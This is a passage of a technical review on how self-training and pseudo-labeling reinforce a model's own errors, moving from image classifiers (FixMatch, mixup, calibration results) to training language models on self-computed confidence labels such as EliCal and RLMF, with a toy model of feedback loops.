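Hard labels push an unsure network toward certainty much more strongly than entropy minimization does, even when its early guess is almost arbitrary. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 34%, 33% and 33%, a hard label raises the leading score by 0.66, while entropy minimization raises it by about 0.007. *Do not trust what you trust* (Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as a likely cause of overconfidence in newer methods, which take a pseudo-label from a lightly altered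 image and train the network to predict it on a heavily altered copy. When both versions have the same top class, the loss is $-\log \max_k p_k$, known as min-entropy. After some training, the top classes matched for more than 80% of the unlabeled images in use.

Soft labels avoid that push, but training on them may not change the model at all. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) proves that a model already minimizes the loss on its own soft labels. The paper also compares hard and soft labels on data that drifted gradually from the original labeled examples. On digits rotated through increasing angles, hard labels reached 83.8% accuracy and soft labels 44.1%. On school portraits from different years, the gap was small, with 82.6% for hard labels and 80.1% for soft labels.

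Hard labels can improve accuracy because the network uses the same weights for every image. Training it to be more certain about a clear picture of a cat also changes how it scores less clear ones. A wrong label affects other images in the same way. Whether training helps overall depends on how many labels are right and which other images they affect, and the gradient contains no information about either.

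### How much damage it does, and what reduces it

In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) measured the effect on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small color photographs with 10 and 100 classes. After training a network on the labeled images for ten passes, they gave every unlabeled image a soft pseudo-label, which they replaced with the network's latest predictions at the end of each pass.

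Soft labels should have done little harm, according to the gradient argument. But these labels were up to one pass old, so they didn't exactly match the current predictions. The method also included an entropy penalty that pushed each prediction toward a single class, because the network could otherwise get stuck for lack of guidance. Another penalty applied to assigning every image to the same class.

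This basic version fitted its pseudo-labels closely and made many errors on new images. Arazo and colleagues tried two remedies. *Mixup* blends two randomly chosen training images and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$x = \delta x_p + (1-\delta)x_q, \qquad y = \delta y_p + (1-\delta)y_q.$$

A 70:30 blend of an image labeled cat and one labeled truck has the target 70% cat, 30% truck. The loss therefore trains the network to predict cat with 70% confidence instead of 100%.

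The other remedy was to require a minimum number of labeled images in each batch of 100. When only 500 CIFAR-10 images are labeled, a random batch contains about one of them, so pseudo-labels dominate the training. The table shows the validation error rates with and without each remedy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic pseudo-labeling | 52.44% | 11.40% | 48.54% |
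| At least 16 labeled images per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% | 46.60% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% | 41.80% |
| Both | 13.68% | 6.90% | 38.78% |

The remedies helped most when labels were scarce. With 500 labels, either remedy alone cut error by more than 17 points, and both together cut it by almost 39. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, even the basic version worked fairly well.

A rough comparison suggests that basic pseudo-labeling can be worse than ignoring the unlabeled images. With 500 labeled images, the basic method had an error of 52.44% on validation images, while training on the labeled images alone gave a test error of 43.64% in a separate comparison that used stronger data augmentation. With 4,000 labels, pseudo-labeling did better, with an error of 11.40% against 19.26% for labeled images alone.

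Arazo and colleagues also tracked how certain the network was about the images it misclassified. Its certainty rose sharply during basic training but stayed lower with mixup. Requiring a minimum number of labeled images in each batch also helped when only 500 labels were available. The rise is more direct evidence of confirmation bias than the error rates are, because it shows the network becoming more certain of its wrong predictions.

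Mixup softens right and wrong labels alike, so it limits the network's confidence without identifying mistakes. Requiring a minimum number of labeled examples in each batch keeps the network training on answers someone has checked. A higher minimum was not always better. With 500 labels, error was 13.14% with a minimum of 8 and 19.40% with a minimum of 64, perhaps because the network saw the same few images too often at the higher minimum.

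The result also depended on the network's architecture. Wide ResNet-28-2, trained with both remedies and 500 labels, still had an error rate of 29.50%. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and making extra changes to the images lowered the error rate to 10.94%.

### Errors made early and errors there from the start

If training on hard labels changes uncertain predictions the most, early mistakes should matter most. Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) tested this in *Training from a Better Start Point* using "two moons", an artificial dataset of points forming two interlocking crescents. They used FlexMatch, a pseudo-labeling method that adjusts its confidence threshold for each class. With 5, 10 or 20 labels per class, the final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate. With 2 per class, they were clearly less accurate, and the method corrected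 few of the remaining errors after the first 25 of 200 training iterations.

Wen and colleagues then added better pseudo-labels, obtained by clustering the points, for five passes at different stages of training. Over 20 runs, accuracy improved most when they added them at the start. This fits the idea that early errors become entrenched, but labels improved early also have more time to affect training, and the test used a very simple problem.

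Mistakes also build up in tasks that don't involve images. *Combating Confirmation Bias* (Ding, Yin and colleagues, 2023) studied matching entries for the same person, place or thing across two databases. A simple method repeatedly added its closest matches to the training data. Both correct and wrong matches accumulated from one iteration to the next, so a growing number of correct labels can hide a growing number of false ones. Many of the wrong matches were there from the first iteration.

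Chen, Jiang and colleagues, in *Debiased Self-Training for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022), separate the errors a model starts with from those that self-training adds. For each class, let $B$ be the share of images that get a wrong pseudo-label. If $f_0$ is the model before self-training and $f_1$ the model after it, then

$$B(f_1) = \underbrace{B(f_0)}_{\text{data bias}} + \underbrace{B(f_1)-B(f_0)}_{\text{training bias}}.$$

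*Data bias* comes from which labeled images were sampled and from what the network learned in earlier training. *Training bias* is the change in bias that self-training causes, which can be negative.

Chen and colleagues examined FixMatch, a widely used method that trains only on pseudo-labels above a fixed confidence threshold, on CIFAR-100 with four labeled images per class. Accuracy rose from 60% to 80% on some classes and fell from 15% to zero on others. In the equation's terms, the training bias was about −0.20 for the stronger classes and about +0.15 for the weaker ones. They call this the Matthew effect, after the saying that the rich get richer.

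Starting from a network pre-trained on labeled photographs, FixMatch raised average accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 48.2% to 53.1%, but this hid an average accuracy of only 1.0% on the 20 worst classes. The accuracy of the pseudo-labels fell during training to below 60%. In *Debiased Learning From Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that FixMatch also gave far more pseudo-labels to some classes than to others, even when the unlabeled images were evenly divided among the classes, and that the trained model inherited the skew.

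Debiased Self-Training reduces training bias by giving the network two output heads. One learns only from true labels and produces the pseudo-labels. The other learns from those pseudo-labels and is discarded after training. The heads share the same features, so the pseudo-labels can still improve what the network extracts from an image without directly training the head that produces them. This design raised accuracy from 53.1% to 60.6%. Accuracy reached only 53.4% when two heads labeled images for each other and both learned from pseudo-labels.

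To reduce data bias, the method trains a third head to classify the labeled images correctly while making its other predictions differ as much as possible from the pseudo-labels. It then adjusts the features so that even this head's predictions differ less from the pseudo-labels. This raised accuracy to 70.4%, and average accuracy on the 20 worst classes to 34.5%. The method used no new labels, so learning better features can fix some initial errors. But like entropy minimization, it relies on good enough features placing images of the same class close together.

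### Are pseudo-labeled classifiers well calibrated?

Growing confidence is a problonly if it outpaces accuracy, since a network that is usually right should be fairly certain. On CIFAR-100, Mishra and colleagues found that three pseudo-labeling methods were all more accurate but worse calibrated than a network trained only on the few labeled images. Label scarcity alone can't explain the difference, because that network had the same few labels. On another image set, the highest scores for wrong classes rose from about 7.5 to nearly 12.5 after pseudo-labeling.

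*CalibrateMix* (Rahman, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) gives more detailed figures. The table shows its results for FixMatch on CIFAR-100 alongside those for a fully supervised network. The last column adds ECE to accuracy, which gives the average confidence if the network is overconfident at every confidence level.

| Labeled images per class | Error | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
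| 4 | 44.5% | 0.359 | 91% |
| 25 | 29.9% | 0.212 | 91% |
| 100 | 22.9% | 0.157 | 93% |
| All, without pseudo-labels | 19.4% | 0.068 | 87% |

Accuracy rises from 56% to 77% over the first three rows, but the implied confidence hardly changes. FixMatch seems to reach about the same high confidence however often it is right, as expected from the hard-label gradient. Fewer than 65% of predictions with more than 90% confidence were correct.

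Pseudo-labels harm calibration much less when most of them are right. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, FixMatch had an error rate of 3.7% and an ECE of 0.010 with four labels per class. On STL-10, which comes with a large extra set of unlabeled images, FixMatch with 100 labels per class was more accurate and better calibrated than the fully supervised network. Its ECE was 0.042, compared with 0.241 for the supervised network.

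The study also found that random mixup can worsen calibration when labels are scarce. With 25 labels per CIFAR-100 class, it lowered FixMatch's ECE from 0.212 to 0.148. With only 4 per class, it raised ECE from 0.359 to 0.381 and error from 44.5% to 50.5%. Rahman and colleagues argue that random mixing can combine two wrong pseudo-labels and spread the error. Their own method always pairs a labeled image with a pseudo-labeled one. It reached an ECE of 0.127 with 25 labels per class, but with 4 it only lowered FixMatch's ECE from 0.359 to 0.354.

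Poor calibration in turn lets more wrong labels through. *CaliMatch* (2025) proves that if a method keeps only pseudo-labels with confidence above $\tau$ and has calibration error $\eta$, at least a fraction $\tau - \eta$ of those labels are correct. That guarantee weakens as training on wrong labels makes calibration worse. Li and Qin (2026), in *Are We Overconfident in Models and Results for Semi-Supervised 3D Medical Image Segmentation?*, call the end point "calibration collapse". In the limit, training on hard labels drives confidence to 100% even where the label is wrong, so confidence alone can no longer reveal the error. This limit follows from the loss function, and a real training run may stop well short of it.

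Schmutz, Humbert and Mattei (2022), in *Don't fear the unlabelled*, point out that most semi-supervised methods minimize a biased estimate of the true expected loss, and that the bias remains however much unlabeled data they use. Removing it gave better-calibrated models. *FARCLUSS* (2025), a method for labeling every pixel of an image, spreads each target over several plausible classes. The expected calibration error of the network that produced its labels stayed low and didn't rise late in training. Whether a model that learns from its own output reinforces its mistakes therefore depends on the targets and training scheme.

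### From class labels to confidence labels

Agreement labels, like pseudo-labels, come from the model rather than an answer key. But they train a language model to report its confidence in an answer it already gives, whereas pseudo-labels train a classifier to predict a particular class.

Suppose the model's stated confidence is $s = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, where $u$ is an adjustable score, and the developer trains it toward a label $c$ with the standard loss for probabilities. The gradient has the same form as before:

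$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = s - c.$$

Training now pulls confidence toward $c$ and stops there. If the model answers Sydney eight times out of ten when asked for Australia's capital, its agreement label is 80%. Training on that label lowers a stated confidence of 95% but raises one of 60%, so it can make the model more confident in a wrong answer. A hard pseudo-label for Sydney would keep pushing confidence toward 100%.

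The effect of training also depends on where the label comes from. Training on agreement can change a model's stated confidence because the two often differ. If the label were the model's current stated confidence, $s$ would equal $c$ and training would change nothing, just as with a soft label equal to the current prediction. Self-judgement labels change little when the model's judgement of an answer already matches the confidence it states. If a developer rounds agreement to "sure" or "unsure", the target becomes hard again, and training pushes every answer above the cutoff toward full confidence.

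Taking many samples also preserves information that a single top prediction discards. The table compares the labels for a question with one right answer.

| Model's sampled answers | Hard pseudo-label for the top answer | Agreement label | Graded label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% one wrong answer, 30% right, 20% another wrong answer | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 98% one wrong answer, 2% right | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
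| 98% right, 2% wrong | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Agreement is a large improvement over a hard label in the first row, but it offers almost no protection in the second, where the error is stable. For answers that vary, the danger is therefore smaller than the classifier research suggests, but the research applies nearly in full to wrong answers the model gives every time.

In a classifier, the same scores determine both the prediction and its confidence, so raising confidence in "cat" also makes that prediction harder to change. In confidence training, a developer can separate the two by freezing the language model and training only a small output layer for confidence, which leaves the answers unchanged. The model may become more confident in an error it makes consistently, but the error becomes no harder to correct with later training.

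That protection weakens when confidence training updates weights that the answers also depend on. Hosseini and colleagues trained a model only to state a confidence figure, and its reasoning became shorter. Debiased Self-Training is a partial parallel, because its labeling head never learns from pseudo-labels but the features beneath it do. The parallel is only partial because the head also has true labels to learn from.

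Lee's network produced new labels after every weight update, so an error could reinforce itself thousands of times in one training run. A confidence pipeline usually computes its labels before each round and keeps them fixed throughout. A language model has also already learned far more than a classifier trained on four pictures of each class, so fewer of its first labels should be near-random guesses.

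Self-labeled introspection training may have no true labels, which is one disadvantage compared with the classifiers described here. Those classifiers all had some, sometimes as few as two per class, and Arazo and colleagues' best result with 500 labels depended on including some labeled examples in every batch. A developer could still soften the confidence targets, as mixup softens class labels, but that would lower the model's stated confidence in both its right answers and its stable errors.

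## What changes after one round of training on self-computed confidence?

Ni and colleagues ran the largest test of a single round. Their method, EliCal, first trains a model on agreement labels, computed from its own answers, for more than half a million questions, and then on labels from an answer key for 1,000. They measured the model's confidence after each stage, so we can tell what it learned from each kind of label.

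### The two stages of EliCal

Ni and colleagues took 567,647 factual questions from five public datasets and computed an agreement label for each from 20 samples. They froze the language model's own weights and trained two additions. One was a low-rank adapter, a set of small matrices that adjust the computations in each layer. The other was an output head that turns the model's internal state at the last token of the question, $h(q)$, into a confidence figure:

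$$\hat c(q) = w^\top h(q) + b.$$

The head therefore gives its figure before the model has written any of its answer. Stage one fits that figure to the agreement labels over the full set of questions, $Q$:

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\bigl(\hat c(q) - c_{\text{agree}}(q)\bigr)^2.$$

Stage two starts from the adapter and head that stage one produced, and fits them to graded labels on a random set of 1,000 questions, $Q_{\text{small}}$:

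$$L_2 = \frac{1}{|Q_{\text{small}}|}\sum_{q \in Q_{\text{small}}}\bigl(\hat c(q) - c_{\text{graded}}(q)\bigr)^2.$$

Only the target changes. Stage two needs 1,000 reference answers but 20,000 judgements, because a grader has to compare 20 sampled answers with each reference. A larger language model did the grading.

A developer can switch the adapter off when the model answers questions, so this training doesn't have to change any answers. Ni and colleagues released the original models' answers, with both kinds of label, as a benchmark called HonestyBench. It also includes five datasets they kept out of training.

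### Good labels and bad labels, both copied

The table gives AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. "Direct report" means that the untrained model stated its confidence in words when asked.

| Dataset | Direct report | Agreement of 20 samples | After stage one | After stage two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.702 | 0.902 | 0.862 | 0.875 |
| Natural Questions | 0.640 | 0.807 | 0.779 | 0.824 |
| HotpotQA | 0.665 | 0.801 | 0.773 | 0.845 |
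| ParaRel | 0.708 | 0.629 | 0.621 | 0.843 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.650 | 0.554 | 0.544 | 0.821 |
| Average of the five unseen datasets | 0.671 | 0.702 | 0.697 | 0.845 |

On TriviaQA, agreement between the model's answers separated right answers from wrong ones very well, and the trained model's confidence did so nearly as well. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions take more than one step to answer, the model's answers agreed with each other almost as much when they were wrong as when they were right. After training on those labels, the model's confidence was no better than the labels, even though 2WikiMultihopQA supplied about 167,000 of the training questions, more than any other dataset.

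The trained model followed its labels on the other datasets too. Agreement had an AUROC anywhere from 0.554 to 0.902 across the ten datasets, and the trained model was never more than 0.055 away from it. Three other models repeated the pattern on 2WikiMultihopQA:

| Model | Agreement | After stage one | After stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.570 | 0.560 | 0.819 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.566 | 0.526 | 0.817 |
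| Llama-3-8B | 0.611 | 0.557 | 0.748 |

These scores pool stable errors with every other kind of mistake, so they show copying only at the level of whole datasets.

On ParaRel and 2WikiMultihopQA, the 7B model's direct report had been a better guide to correctness than agreement. With ten worked examples in the prompt, it reached 0.732 on 2WikiMultihopQA. A developer who switched to the stage-one head would have lost information about which of those answers were wrong. The comparison isn't exact, because the direct report is text and the head reads an internal state. The model's original weights were intact, so it could still give the better report.

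Training on the 1,000 outside labels then raised AUROC on 2WikiMultihopQA from 0.544 to 0.821. AUROC would not have changed if this training had only lowered the model's confidence scores without reordering them, so it must have changed how the model ranked the questions. A random draw would have included only about 300 labels from 2WikiMultihopQA, so the frozen model's internal states probably already held most of the relevant information, but training on agreement had not rewarded the head for using it.

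The outside labels made much less difference on TriviaQA. Even with correctness labels for all 567,647 questions, the model reached only 0.891, slightly below plain agreement. The 20 samples contain evidence about the answers themselves, which a head that receives only the question lacks. Where agreement works well, a single-pass report takes less compute than sampling but is a little less accurate.

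### How far the numbers came down

Calibration improved more than discrimination. On the five unseen datasets, the average ECE was 0.48 for the direct report, 0.27 for agreement, 0.24 for the model trained on agreement, and 0.06 for the same model after stage two. Slightly more than half of the total improvement therefore came before the model trained on any outside labels.

On 2WikiMultihopQA, the model answered 32% of the questions correctly. If it was overconfident at every level, its ECE implies that its average confidence fell from about 73% in the direct report to about 56% after stage one, which is a substantial correction but still far too confident. On SQuAD, one of the unseen datasets, the labels and the trained model both had an ECE of 0.31, and training on outside labels cut the model's ECE to 0.10. On TriviaQA, however, the model trained on agreement already had an ECE of 0.03,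 and stage two raised it slightly to 0.06.

A method can also have a low ECE but be poor at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Ni and colleagues tested Thermometer, a method that adjusts the model's temperature. It had an average ECE of 0.07 on the unseen datasets, almost as low as EliCal's, but an AUROC of only 0.639. The temperatures were mostly between 5 and 10, high enough to pull confidence on every question down toward the model's average accuracy.

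For each trained model, Ni and colleagues chose which checkpoint (a version saved during training) to report by its performance on the test sets of the five training datasets. The scores on those test sets are therefore probably a little too high, and choosing a checkpoint required an answer key even for the stage-one model. The copying result still holds, because picking a favorable checkpoint would tend to raise AUROC, and AUROC on 2WikiMultihopQA was still near chance. The unseen datasets were not used in the choice, although most of their questions also come from Wikipedia and have the same free-form style.

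### Two samples taught nearly as well as twenty

Ni and colleagues repeated stage one with fewer samples per question. The averages in this table cover the five training datasets.

| Samples per question | Agreement, average AUROC | After stage one, average | After stage two, average | After stage one, 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.707 | 0.844 | 0.525 |
| 5 | 0.714 | 0.715 | 0.845 | 0.541 |
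| 10 | 0.728 | 0.714 | 0.845 | 0.542 |
| 20 | 0.736 | 0.712 | 0.844 | 0.544 |

A label from two samples can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If the true rate of agreement is 70%, it is typically off by 32 points, compared with 10 points for a label from twenty samples. Yet the model trained on two-sample labels ranked answers better than the labels themselves did, because training averages out the sampling noise. On PopQA, an unseen dataset, the trained model had an AUROC of 0.753, compared with 0.663 for two-sample agreement.

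*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) bases its method on the same fact. A single comparison between two answers gives a yes or a no, but the average over many draws equals the true rate of agreement. The method pools these comparisons across questions, so it can learn to predict agreement without measuring it precisely on any one question. Agreement and accuracy were positively correlated across the study's 36 combinations of model and dataset.

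This favors spending a fixed budget on more questions rather than more samples per question. Neither would have fixed the labels on 2WikiMultihopQA. Going from two samples per question to twenty raised the trained model's AUROC there by 0.02, while 1,000 graded questions raised it by 0.28.

### Training for faithfulness

EliCal's second stage aims at factual calibration, while Liu and colleagues focus mainly on faithful calibration. In their method, reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF), the model writes a confidence figure after each sentence of its response. For each question, the training algorithm samples 32 responses and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average.

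Let $c_i$ be the confidence the model states for sentence $i$, and let $g_i$ be the share of its other sampled responses that are consistent with that sentence. Liu and colleagues treat $g_i$ as the model's true confidence. Let $a$ be 1 if the response is correct according to the answer key and 0 if it isn't. Apart from two terms that reward the right output format, the reward for a response of $N$ sentences is

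$$R = 12\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[1-(c_i-g_i)^2\bigr] \;+\; \bigl[1-(\bar c-a)^2\bigr] \;+\; a,$$

where $\bar c$ is the average stated confidence. The first term rewards faithfulness, the second rewards factual calibration, and the third rewards right answers.

The weights determine how much the answer key can influence the confidence figure. For a one-sentence response that is right with probability $p$, setting the derivative of the expected reward to zero gives the most profitable figure:

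$$c^* = \frac{12\,g + p}{13}.$$

If the model gives the same wrong answer on every sample, then $g = 1$ and $p = 0$, and stating a confidence of 12/13, or 92%, maximizes its reward. The model that names Sydney as Australia's capital eight times out of ten maximizes its reward by stating 74% when it answers Sydney and 26% when it answers Canberra. The correctness term moves each figure only one-thirteenth of the way from how often the model gives that answer to the correct value, which is 0% for Sydney and 100% for Canberra.

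The metacognitive part of the method gives faithfulness even more weight. The model also estimates how well its stated figures match its own uncertainty. If a response is more faithful than the group's average, the algorithm multiplies that advantage by a factor between 1 and 2, depending on how accurate the estimate was.

In RLMF, Liu and colleagues recompute the confidence target $g_i$ from the current model's samples throughout training, whereas EliCal computes its agreement labels once. RLMF is therefore closer to Lee's image classifier, which relabeled its data after every update. Because the target changes with the model, the model can also increase its reward by changing its answers. If its answers become more consistent, high confidence becomes faithful, whether or not the answers are right.

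RLMF improved faithfulness, as intended. Liu and colleagues score faithfulness on a scale where 0.5 means no connection and 1 means a perfect match. Averaged over ten datasets, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83. The untrained models had expressed doubt in words and the trained ones in numbers, but when another model turned the numbers into hedged sentences, the scores were still 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. Reinforcement learning without the metacognitive part scored 0.77 on Llama and 0.51 on Qwen.

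Liu and colleagues used only PopQA for reinforcement learning and describe the results as generalizing to nine other datasets. But they had first fine-tuned each model on examples from all ten datasets, with confidence figures based on agreement among 20 samples.

That preliminary step is one round of training on agreement labels. On its own, it raised Llama's faithfulness from 0.60 to 0.72, but Qwen's accuracy fell from 55% to 45%.

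The evidence on factual calibration is weaker than it looks, because the study's Brier score compares correctness with the agreement among the model's samples rather than with the model's stated confidence. The study reports that the average score fell after training from 0.33 to 0.26 for Llama and from 0.31 to 0.19 for Qwen, while accuracy rose from 31% to 41% and from 55% to 57%. Agreement therefore became a better guide to correctness, but the scores don't directly show whether the confidence figures a user would see became more accurate.

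Even by that measure, Llama did poorly. Using the model's average accuracy on each dataset as the confidence for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.24 or lower, which is better than Llama's 0.26. The reward for stated confidence gives agreement twelve times as much weight as correctness, so there is little reason to expect stated confidence to do much better.

RLMF also relies on an answer key for its 2,000 training questions. In early runs on Llama, removing the accuracy term from the reward cut accuracy on PopQA from 39% to 27%. Removing the factual calibration term raised the Brier score from 0.51 to 0.56.

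### Labels that only sound self-computed

*Position* (2026) argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves across a wide range of tasks. It makes an exception for calibration, because the model can't compute its own accuracy and needs "some external source of ground truth". Several methods whose names suggest self-labeling also use external ground truth.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, used graded labels. Their formula counts how many of ten sampled answers match the reference answer, although they describe the labels as coming from "self-consistency". They fine-tuned two small models on GSM8K's grade-school math problems, applying the loss only to the tokens that state the confidence.

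Llama-3.2-3B's AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.506 to 0.813, and its ECE fell from 0.207 to 0.057. About 20% of its responses included self-checking, up from under 1.5%, although the training data contained no examples of it. Its responses were longest when its confidence was low. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems that it hadn't trained on, accuracy rose from 41% to 57% and ECE fell from 0.473 to 0.178.

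A control run by Jang and colleagues, with confidence labels assigned at random, suggests which of these gains depended on the labels being right. ECE was about 0.05 worse than with the real labels, which puts it near 0.11, still only about half of the untrained model's 0.207. Accuracy and response length fell most of the way back to their starting values. So a large part of the improvement in ECE seems to come from training the model not to state very high confidence so routinely, which even uninformative labels can do. This is a reason for caution when a study's only evidence that its labels were good is a lower ECE.

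In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tried to repair overconfidence caused by reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, whose original training ended with reinforcement learning, on examples from seven tasks. They call part of the method "self-distillation" because the model writes its own solutions to the mathematics and trivia questions. They use an answer key to select which solutions become examples of good answers. The key also determines whether the right response to "Is this answer correct?" is yes or no in the examples that teach the model to judge its own work. The other tasks use the datasets' original labels.

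Xie and colleagues also trained the model on the same data with two other methods: GRPO, the family of reinforcement learning RLMF uses, and DPO, which trains a model to prefer one response over another. The results are averages over the seven tasks.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
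| Preference training (DPO) | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

All three methods had access to the same outside information, but only supervised fine-tuning produced good confidence. The reason is in the objectives. Suppose an answer is right with probability $p$, and the model says "yes, it is correct" with probability $s$. The reinforcement-learning reward is 1 for a correct judgement and 0 for an incorrect one, so the expected reward is

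$$sp + (1-s)(1-p) = (1-p) + s(2p-1).$$

This is a straight line in $s$, so the reward is highest when the model always outputs yes if $p$ is above one-half and always outputs no if $p$ is below it. The supervised loss, $-p\log s-(1-p)\log(1-s)$, is lowest at $s = p$.

The trivia results fit this closely. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence. After reinforcement learning, one group was right 44% of the time with an average confidence of 1%, and the next was right 67% of the time with an average confidence of 96%. After supervised fine-tuning, a group that was right 44% of the time had an average confidence of 46%, and a group that was right 64% of the time had an average confidence of 64%.

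The miscalibration comes more from the all-or-nothing reward than from reinforcement learning itself. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with a Brier-type reward based on real correctness, and ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049.

*Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to estimate its confidence in a single pass "without requiring any labeled data", so the labels have to come from the model itself. The estimate then helps decide how many answers to sample, for instance by stopping as soon as one has high enough confidence. Errors in self-computed labels do fairly little harm in this use. If the model confidently gives the same wrong answer each time, sampling stops too early, but further samples would mostly have repeated the mistake. The same estimate would do more harm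 if a user took it as the chance that the answer is true.

### What one round leaves in place

One round of training on agreement labels at least partly corrects general overconfidence and averages out the noise in individual labels. The model also learns to rank answers as agreement does, even if that ranking is poor. The studies that got both good discrimination and a low ECE after one round used an answer key.

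The EliCal experiments partly test whether training on agreement labels (stage one) entrenches a model's errors or only copies them. Ni and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 outside labels without stage one. If stage one made bad confidence harder to correct, these models should have done better than the ones that went through both stages. Instead, they had a lower AUROC in 39 of 40 comparisons across four models and ten datasets. For Qwen2.5-7B on 2WikiMultihopQA, where the agreement labels were close to useless, training on 1,000 outside labels gave an AUROC of 0.762 without stage one and 0.821 with it. Stage one seems to have taught the model something general about estimating confidence, even where the estimates were poor.

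The exception was Llama-3-8B on 2WikiMultihopQA. It reached 0.771 with outside labels alone and 0.748 after both stages, so some of what it had learned from agreement may have persisted. The gap disappeared when Ni and colleagues used outside labels for every training question.

This test covers only the confidence figure, because EliCal leaves the answering model frozen. Other methods train weights that also affect the answers, so accuracy can rise or fall. Jang and colleagues found that accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 15 points, whereas Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 7.5 points after similar training on a small model. In both cases, the labels described how the model answered before training. Once its answers change, the developer has to decide whether to keep those labels or compute new ones from the trained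 model.

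## What happens when the trained model produces the next labels?

If a developer trains a model on its own confidence labels and then uses it to produce new ones, errors from the first round can affect the second. How much they do depends on whether the training can change the model's answers and whether it rewards the model for agreeing with itself.

### Three ways to run another round

In a *frozen-answer* design such as EliCal's, the developer trains only a confidence head or a detachable adapter and leaves the answering model unchanged. There is no feedback because new samples come from the same model as the old ones, so the expected agreement label stays the same. A model that answered Sydney eight times out of ten still does, and its false confidence persists but doesn't grow. Feedback can return if the developer takes the next labels from the trained confidence report and rounds them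 to "sure" or "unsure", because these hard labels push the report toward the extremes.

In a *fixed-label* design, the same weights produce the model's confidence reports and its answers, but the developer computes the labels only once, before training. This prevents errors from building up from one label to the next, but the labels can go out of date as training changes the answers. Suppose the model learns to state 80% confidence in Sydney, while the same training makes it answer Sydney 95% of the time. Its stated confidence is then 15 points below the rate at which it gives that answer.

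In a *rewarded-agreement* design, the developer keeps recomputing labels from the current model and also rewards answers that match the majority. This is full feedback, because each update strengthens the majority that the next labels measure. Some methods fall between these designs. Hosseini and colleagues update their labels each round but don't reward agreement. RLMF encourages more consistent answers but also rewards correct ones.

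### A toy calculation of full feedback

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the more common one with probability $q$. The developer draws answers in pairs, throws away the pairs that disagree, and trains the model to answer in the proportions that remain. Both answers in a pair are the common one with probability $q^2$ and both are the other one with probability $(1-q)^2$. If the model learns perfectly, its new probability is

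$$q' = \frac{q^2}{q^2 + (1-q)^2}.$$

Each round squares the odds of the more common answer, so 3 to 2 becomes 9 to 4. Starting from 60%, its probability rises to 69%, 84%, 96% and nearly 100% over four rounds. This happens whether or not the answer is correct, so the chance of a right answer rises from 60% to nearly 100% if the more common answer is Canberra, but falls from 40% to nearly zero if it is Sydney. Even a 51% majority passes 99% after seven rounds.

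Suppose there are 100 such questions. On 50 of them, the model gives its common answer 60% of the time, and that answer is right for 30 of the 50. On the other 50, it gives its common answer 90% of the time, and that answer is right for 45. The agreement labels therefore start out perfectly calibrated for the common answers.

| Round | Agreement, first 50 | Agreement, other 50 | Common answer is right | A single sampled answer is right | ECE of the agreement labels |
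|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 75% | 67% | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 75% | 71% | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 75% | 73% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 75% | 75% | 0.23 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 75% | 0.25 |

The model gains no knowledge, since its most common answer is right on the same 75 questions throughout. A single sampled answer still becomes more accurate, because the model learns to give its most common answer every time. A developer who tracked only accuracy would see steady improvement while the confidence labels went from perfectly calibrated to 25 points too high. The labels also stop separating right answers from wrong ones. By the fourth round, 20 samples would agree completely on nearly every question, so the labels' AUROC falls from 0.70 to about 0.5.

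Real training methods sharpen at a different pace but tend toward the same end. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyze a reward of 1 for every answer that matches the majority and 0 for the rest, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the previous model. If $p$ is the probability of the majority answer, training to the optimum would change it to

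$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}.$$

This multiplies the odds by a fixed amount instead of squaring them, and a real update makes only part of that change. He et al. conclude that repeated updates put all the probability on the initial majority answer. They assume that this answer keeps its majority and that every update raises its probability. Strictly, these assumptions don't guarantee the conclusion, because the increases could shrink so quickly that the probability levels off below 1. Their experiments suggest that it usually doesn't level off this way.

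### Training on votes: early gains, later collapse

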